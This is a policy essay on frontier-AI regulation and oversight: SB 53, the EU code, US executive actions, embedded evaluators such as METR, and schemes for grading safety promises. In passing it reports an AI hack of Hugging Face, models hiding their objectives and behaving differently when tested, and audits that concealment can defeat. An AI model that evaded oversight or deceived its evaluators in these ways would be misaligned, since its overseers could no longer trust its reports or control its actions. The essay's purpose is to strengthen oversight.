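A company can withdraw a voluntary promise by publishing a new version of the document that contained it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) makes that harder for some promises. It requires a company to write its own safety plan, publish it and comply with it, and the attorney general can sue a company that doesn't.

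### California's SB 53

GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the final text of the law, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold. Every developer of such a model has some duties, and heavier ones apply to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

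A large developer's framework must describe how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and responds to incidents. It must also describe how the company reviews this evidence before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. The law sets no minimum standard for the framework's contents, so a company that accurately described a weak threshold and kept to it would comply.

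By the time a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can contain all of this. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the original for five years. Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and stay confidential.

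The law also limits marginal-risk arguments. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that anyone can already get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount information that is already in a textbook, but not information that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for a missing document, an unreported incident, a false statement or a failure to follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have duties too, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.956 billion, which is $1 million in less than eight minutes. A long lapse might count as many violations, but the text includes no rule for counting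 them.

The ban on false statements covers more than the framework. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could violate the ban. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

Whether SB 53 enforces a promise can depend on which document contains it. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as "our voluntary framework". The compliance framework covers cyberattacks as well as weapons, sabotage and loss of control. When OpenAI failed to update its Preparedness Framework in time, it likewise broke an expectation in a voluntary document, which probably isn't the one SB 53 enforces. A court could disagree, because the law defines a framework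 broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report of a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief and award legal fees. These protections cover only staff who manage such risks, so an engineer in another role who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

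### The break-in that SB 53 missed

Under California's SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face about seven months after the law took effect, and that the law didn't cover the break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake.

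The definitions explain the gap. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk.

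Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late changes limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. An earlier analysis from the California Assembly describes a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030, which the final law doesn't include.

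The attorney general does not appear to have filed any public lawsuit under SB 53 as of early December 2026, though the state could be investigating without announcing it. One possible test case is a gap in Anthropic's biology filter, which didn't run on contractors' chats until April 2026, three months after the law took effect. That gap would violate the law only if Anthropic's compliance framework promised filters on those chats.

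### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, protect the model and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

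Signatories commit to going ahead with a model only if its risks fall within the tiers they have defined as acceptable. California's law has no such condition. Signatories still write their own criteria, but they have to give the European Commission's AI Office their unredacted framework and a detailed report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The public may get only summaries.

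The code also covers a broader range of incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property. In Europe, a company could therefore have to report a theft of weights even if nobody was hurt.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, a month before OpenAI released Astra. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion of turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation.

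### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, then signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

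The larger difference between the New York and California laws may be the regulator. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to write rules as well as enforce them, so it could fill gaps that California would have to close with a new law. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

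### The duties set against the four decisions

| Decision | California's SB 53 (New York's act is similar) | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model | Publish risk assessments and follow the company's own framework | Go ahead only if risks meet the company's own criteria, and report to the AI Office |
| Who gets access | Publish intended uses and general restrictions | Consider releasing in stages as one possible safeguard |
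| How to divide compute | No duty | Give staff who manage risk enough compute |
| Who can decide and stop | Describe internal governance | Assign responsibility for managing, overseeing and checking risk |

Suppose in one week a large developer releases a new model, halves free users' allowance and moves a tenth of its safety teams' chips to a product launch. For the release, it must publish a report in California and give the EU's AI Office a fuller one. Neither California nor EU law requires it to announce or justify the cut for free users. Moving the chips might breach the EU code if the safety teams no longer had enough, but the code doesn't set an amount. In California, moving them would be a violation only if the company's framework had promised the teams that compute.

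These laws therefore cover release and risk management much better than access or compute, though even on release they mostly regulate procedure. They are meant to prevent catastrophes, so they don't address decisions such as reducing a free usage allowance. SB 53 does separately address access to computing, by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access for researchers. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027. This part of the law depends on funding from the legislature, and it wouldn't affect how OpenAI or Anthropic divides its own chips.

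### What a share sale adds

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement contained a materially false statement, or left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. A separate antifraud rule, 10b-5, can cover blog posts and interviews, but investors who sue under it must prove intent or recklessness.

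In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that a company can be liable if it leaves out facts that undermine the basis for the opinion. If a prospectus stated "we believe our safeguards are adequate" and the company knew that an important filter had been off for months, it could be liable for omitting that fact even if the belief was sincere.

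OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement for an IPO but had not decided on timing (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). It must make the draft public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Altman also published a long post with the announcement, arguing for broad distribution of AI (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). In September the company ruled out an IPO in 2026, citing safety (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026).

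Investors therefore can't yet see how an OpenAI prospectus would describe "a personal AGI" for everyone. The company might have to add that it may lack the chips, that free users may get a weaker model, and that some governments may not allow the product. But the law can also encourage vagueness. Courts often dismiss lawsuits over statements of general optimism because no reasonable investor would rely on them, so saying "AI should benefit everyone" is legally safer than committing to a number and a date.

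The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic also warns that the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover.

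Mowshowitz still thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A long risk section is partly a legal defence, because shareholders can sue over a warning the company left out but rarely over one it included. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers little of the danger to people other than investors, and calls for a second prospectus written for the public. SB 53 and securities law also separate harm to investors from harm to others. SB 53 doesn't count a fall in the value of shares as damage, while investors who sue over a prospectus seek compensation for that loss.

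The filing did reveal facts that no AI law required Anthropic to publish. Rijo reports commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic also disclosed that its founders would hold a share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) says investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after a missed revenue target. That question became more pressing in November, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion and its shares began trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

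### Bills that would go further

Congress had passed none of its main frontier AI bills by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, has no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
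- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It could also lead to limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its provisions would start only after 18 months.

All three would leave stronger state laws in place. By contrast, a White House executive order of 11 December 2025 tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court challenge could suspend one.

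California legislators introduced several stricter bills on 7 December 2026. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AB 1, which would build on SB 53, and SB 27, which would cap the share of compute that goes to AI research and set minimum spending on safety and security. SB 27 would regulate a decision that current laws leave almost entirely to the developer. Another California proposal would station independent auditors inside AI companies (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026).

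### Better conduct or better paperwork

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather better information for later laws. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own protections, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives officials some means of checking it. The report also calls for more complete incident reporting and stronger outside assessment. One coauthor has since joined Anthropic, and one of the group's advisers has joined OpenAI.

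Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 partly because it would "formalize practices" that the company and several rivals already followed. Critics can argue from the same fact that the law changed little, while supporters can answer that voluntary practices weaken under competition, so it is worth writing them into law while companies still follow them. But SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. If the promise had been in its compliance framework, Anthropic would have had to publish a justification for dropping it, but the law would still have allowed the change.

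The law may discourage firm promises by making them binding. A company that writes "we will test every model for 30 days" can be fined for stopping after 20, whereas a violation of "we will test models appropriately" is much harder to prove. Lawyers will prefer the vaguer wording, which may make the published framework less useful.

There is little evidence yet that these laws have changed a release. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the halts of 2026 happened because the law required it. SB 53 is most likely to improve conduct where a developer's framework contains a promise that someone can check, such as keeping a filter on for all users. An employee who notices that the filter is off can report it with legal protection and give the attorney general a case that doesn't depend on how anyone defines "meaningful" risk.

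## Governments and outside evaluators in the release decision

California's law and the EU's code both leave the decision to release a model to the developer. In June 2026 the US government intervened in two releases without using any law written for AI. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models and asked OpenAI to offer its next model only to customers the administration had approved. By autumn, outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic's offices.

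The administration had previously wanted to stay out of such decisions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* recounts that President Donald Trump told officials in January 2025 to end the Biden administration's measures regulating advanced AI. A White House plan that July treated AI as a race, mainly against China, and a hands-off policy as a way to help America win it. Officials grew more worried in 2026, after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit.

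### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May. The White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness, and the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a process with four steps:

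1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
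4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The tests measure only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although several news reports described them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The order sets no limit on the time between release to partners and release to the public.

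Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or permit. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not rely on it to challenge the decision in court.

The order doesn't mention open-weight models. Such a model could still be covered, since the threshold depends on ability, and its developer could offer the government the same early access. But the ban on licensing also applies to the "publication" and "distribution" of models, so the order is no stricter with open weights, even though nobody can recall them. The 30 days would be most useful for these models, because that period is the last chance to find a dangerous ability before the weights are released. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models,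 and they have little reason to offer the NSA early access.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. Another law firm, Skadden, advises developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) to consider building the 30 days into their release schedules, and thinks the framework could become a foundation for heavier federal oversight. Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

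### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export-control directive. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, quotes the directive's instruction to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", which included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Chatbot companies don't usually know their users' nationalities, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone rather than try to identify the foreign nationals.

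The government said it was acting to protect technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". It also disagreed with Anthropic about a jailbreak, apparently the one Amazon's researchers had found in Fable. There was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is withdrawn. The White House and Anthropic were reported to be working on such a standard only after the directive took effect.

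Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and reached a similar conclusion. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. If he was right, the restriction took a useful tool from defenders while attackers could still get the same capabilities elsewhere. The public had no way of knowing whether officials had classified evidence that Stamos hadn't seen.

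Mythos 5 returned on 26 June after two weeks offline, at first only for selected American organisations. Fable was still offline that day but seems to have been back by early July, when Anthropic was planning how to charge subscribers for it. Access returned during weeks of negotiations between AI executives and officials, so bargaining may have influenced the outcome as much as any repair of the models did.

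The White House order, issued ten days before Lutnick wrote, did not protect Anthropic, because its ban on mandatory licensing limits only what officials can do under that part of the order. Export controls rest on separate powers.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

On 26 June OpenAI announced that only a "small group of trusted partners", approved by the administration, could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) puts the number at roughly 20, none of whom OpenAI had named. Altman had discussed the release with Lutnick two days earlier.

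The reason was again cybersecurity. OpenAI said Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. OpenAI acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks, especially if someone combined the model with other tools. The government therefore asked for more caution than OpenAI's threshold required. Neither side published criteria for choosing the 20 customers.

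OpenAI complied but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". It called the restriction temporary and expected broader access within weeks. By August it was offering Sol through ordinary accounts, so the restriction lasted at most about two months. It also disrupted users less than the action against Anthropic, because nobody had built their work around a model that was not yet on sale.

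OpenAI's restriction resembled the order's fourth step, in which the government helps choose the early users. But in June the agencies were still designing the framework, which was due by 1 August. OpenAI had to answer the government's request that month, two weeks after a rival's models had gone offline, which gave it a strong reason to agree. The agencies completed the framework by early August, with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI taking part.

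### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

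| Layer | What the company should do | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems | How much risk is too much |
| Internal checking | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | How far the team must be from the managers it checks |
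| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | What the auditor may see and publish, and who pays |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive all these reports and make sure that problems are fixed | Whether the committee can stop a release |

The accord sets no deadline for building the layers and no penalty for failing to. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and left room for later legislation. Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

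Meta and xAI have the most to change, since their 2025 frameworks didn't mention audits. OpenAI already has a board-level safety committee that can halt a release, which goes beyond the accord's terms. A company with weak controls could still pass an audit, because auditors check whether controls such as filters work as intended, not whether they are strong enough.

### What each depth of access can establish

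Outside checks range from testing a finished model, through auditing the company's procedures, to working inside the company while it trains and uses the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version is not enough. Some of the worst dangers arise while staff use a model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would gain from the change it recommends, but the timing of the break-in supports its argument.

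*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions through an API, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; concealment |
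| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews | Sloppy practice; favourable results picked from many; ignored release rules | Problems in systems nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampered monitoring equipment |
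| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on the chips themselves, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, the auditor could repeat the company's own tests and confirm that staff followed the release rules. Only the upper levels could support a claim that the company has disclosed every large training run.

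Anthropic left the biology filter off contractors' conversations for eleven months. A first-level audit of the public Claude app would almost certainly have missed this, because the app had its filters on. A second-level audit would have found it only if the auditor had chosen to look at the contractors' system. If a company runs 50 such systems and one has its filter off, an auditor who picks ten at random has a 20 percent chance of finding it. If five have their filters off, the chance of finding at least one is 69 percent. Sampling will therefore probably catch a generally careless company but miss an isolated mistake.

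Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. Companies that spend billions on chips can afford any of these. Confidentiality and immature methods are harder to overcome than cost. In January, they judged that the first level was achievable immediately and the second by mid-2026, but that the third might not be ready until 2027 even with heavy investment. They recommend the second level as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the third level, they would also require that someone other than the company pay the auditor.

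### Anthropic's first embedded evaluators

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, and the company named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it, talk to employees and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

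Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, although it would prefer pooled or government funding, which doesn't yet exist. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the evaluator, Accenture, is also the largest user of Claude Code. Accenture could therefore lose both its fee and its access to the tool if it published a damaging finding.

METR's arrangement involved less financial conflict of interest. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though it accepted free tokens, which it mostly used for data analysis. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, or about 28 person-weeks in total. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, training compute, headcount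 and AI use. METR's access was close to Brundage's second level in depth, but METR used it for a single question, how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and share their conclusions. It wants evaluators who have expertise in frontier models and own no shares in the company. Six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still require redactions.

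This access let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration of research was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private one, Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider who had read only the public report couldn't have known how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold.

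Checks that rely mostly on documents can find mistakes too. METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report in May and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a major field of research.

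After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR was still uncertain how much faster the company's models were improving. Using an index that combines many test results, it estimated that they had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

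Cotra (2026) warned of this problem in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but an AI evaluator often has to decide what the rules should be. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that many researchers can debate what it means. Publication could help competitors, as Anthropic warns, but a company could still publish evidence about how its models behave, which reveals less about how to build them.

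Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people. Most importantly, Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss those supervisors. The criticism of METR's authority is fair, though Gyges undervalues the information METR provides. Although METR couldn't have stopped a release, it told the public that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold, and Anthropic said in a filing five days later that it had.

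### Whether governments should have a say

The NSA has information that no developer can have, such as which flaws foreign spies are already using and which American networks are weakest. Without it, a company could rate a model's hacking skill too high or too low. An elected government also has a better claim than a chief executive to decide what risks the public should bear. Government can widen access as well as restrict it. For example, the June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

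Secrecy weakens that claim to legitimacy. Voters can't judge a threshold they aren't allowed to see, and a developer can't design a model to stay below it. RUSI contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in published articles when the AI Office may demand information or evaluate a model. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but that is a much weaker reason for hiding what kind of ability counts or how long a review can last.

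Political favour is hard to rule out in the June cases. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a security risk after a dispute over using AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic was suing when it received an order that took its products offline, while OpenAI received a request before its launch. The difference may simply reflect timing, because Fable was already on sale and Sol wasn't. But without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor officials can show whether the company was singled out. RUSI adds that being a trusted partner can bring government contracts, so companies have a commercial reason to accept terms they would otherwise resist.

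Customers abroad have even less recourse. A European bank that had built its security work around Mythos 5 lost access overnight because of a dispute it had no part in. RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries towards their own models or open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. If that happens, the restrictions would leave more of the world using models that neither the US government nor an American developer can withdraw.

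A government could keep its evidence secret and still give companies a way to contest a decision. It could state in writing which ability worries it, let the restriction lapse after 30 days unless officials renew it, and allow a judge to examine the classified evidence in private. Embedded evaluators could tell the judge whether the company's account of its model is accurate. These measures would have let Anthropic argue its case to a judge instead of only negotiating with the officials who had shut Fable down, though they would not have settled whether the model's jailbreak was serious.

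## Criteria for judging a plan that gives little detail

Officials and embedded evaluators can ask a developer for its evidence. Almost everyone else has to judge a plan from the announcement, which may be a few hundred words long and give no dates. Researchers have built several schemes for grading AI companies' safety commitments, and the companies have now made enough promises to have a track record.

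### What the existing scores measure

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. Only four companies had published a framework at the time. Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and staff empowerment concern whether the company will follow it, and transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can tell. Experts could grade frameworks in a survey, or in a Delphi study, where they discuss their reasons and may then change their grades. Auditors with access to confidential documents could also apply the rubric. Alaga and colleagues graded only made-up frameworks, as an illustration. They expected inconsistent grades because many criteria are hard to measure objectively.

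Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scale ran from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (exemplary). Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting each other's practices. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more reviewed everything. They revised the scores until few disagreements remained, but did not publish how often they had disagreed at first. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati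 company that came third.

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers conduct as well as documents. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, up to 3 June. Experts on a panel then graded the areas they knew best, weighting each indicator as they saw fit. Because the institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, readers can't tell whether a company's C means that every reviewer gave it a C or that some gave it a B and others a D.

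Only one of these studies reports how often its scorers agreed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to 16 companies. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of 480 answers, or 75.6 percent. Two people answering by coin flip would agree about 50 percent of the time, so this result is about halfway between chance and full agreement. Vague wording in the commitments was a main cause of the disagreements.

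| Company | White House commitments (evidence to 2024) | Published framework (2025) | Overall index grade (Summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI's two percentages differ so much because the studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues gave a point when public evidence showed that a company had taken a step that met a minimum standard, while Stelling and colleagues compared companies with industries that have managed danger for decades. Readers can use the scores to rank companies, but 83 percent isn't the probability that OpenAI will keep its next promise.

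All these schemes focus on safety, so they cover little about access or compute. Alaga and colleagues' criteria include whether staff have enough time, money and talent, but not how a company divides its chips. Stelling and colleagues score access mainly as a safeguard against misuse. None of the institute's 37 indicators covers which customers get which model, or how much compute goes to research, safety or free users.

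### Seven questions to ask of a promise

The seven questions below combine authority, thresholds and outside checks, all taken from the existing schemes, with amounts, resources and deadlines, which get equal weight so that the questions also work for access and compute. Nobody has yet tested how closely different scorers would agree when using them.

For each question, a promise scores 0 if it gives no answer, 1 if its answer is general, and 2 if an outsider could tell whether the company had kept to that answer. The sentences in the table are invented examples, and each weak one would score 1 and each strong one 2.

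| Question | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | "Senior leaders will review each model carefully." | "The chief executive approves each release, the safety committee can veto it, and we publish both decisions that day." |
| On what trigger? | "We will slow down if the risks become serious." | "If a model breaks into ten of the evaluator's 40 test networks, we will not release it to the public." |
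| By what measure? | "Free users will get generous access." | "Every free account will get 50,000 tokens a day on the model that $20 subscribers use." |
| With what resources? | "We are investing heavily in safety." | "Safety teams will have 10,000 of our newest chips that no other team may borrow, and our auditor will publish how many they used." |
| By when? | "We will reach more countries in the coming months." | "Anyone in Kenya or Brazil will be able to open an account by 30 June 2027." |
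| Checked by whom? | "We will work closely with outside experts." | "The evaluator will read our incident logs every quarter and publish its findings without our approval." |
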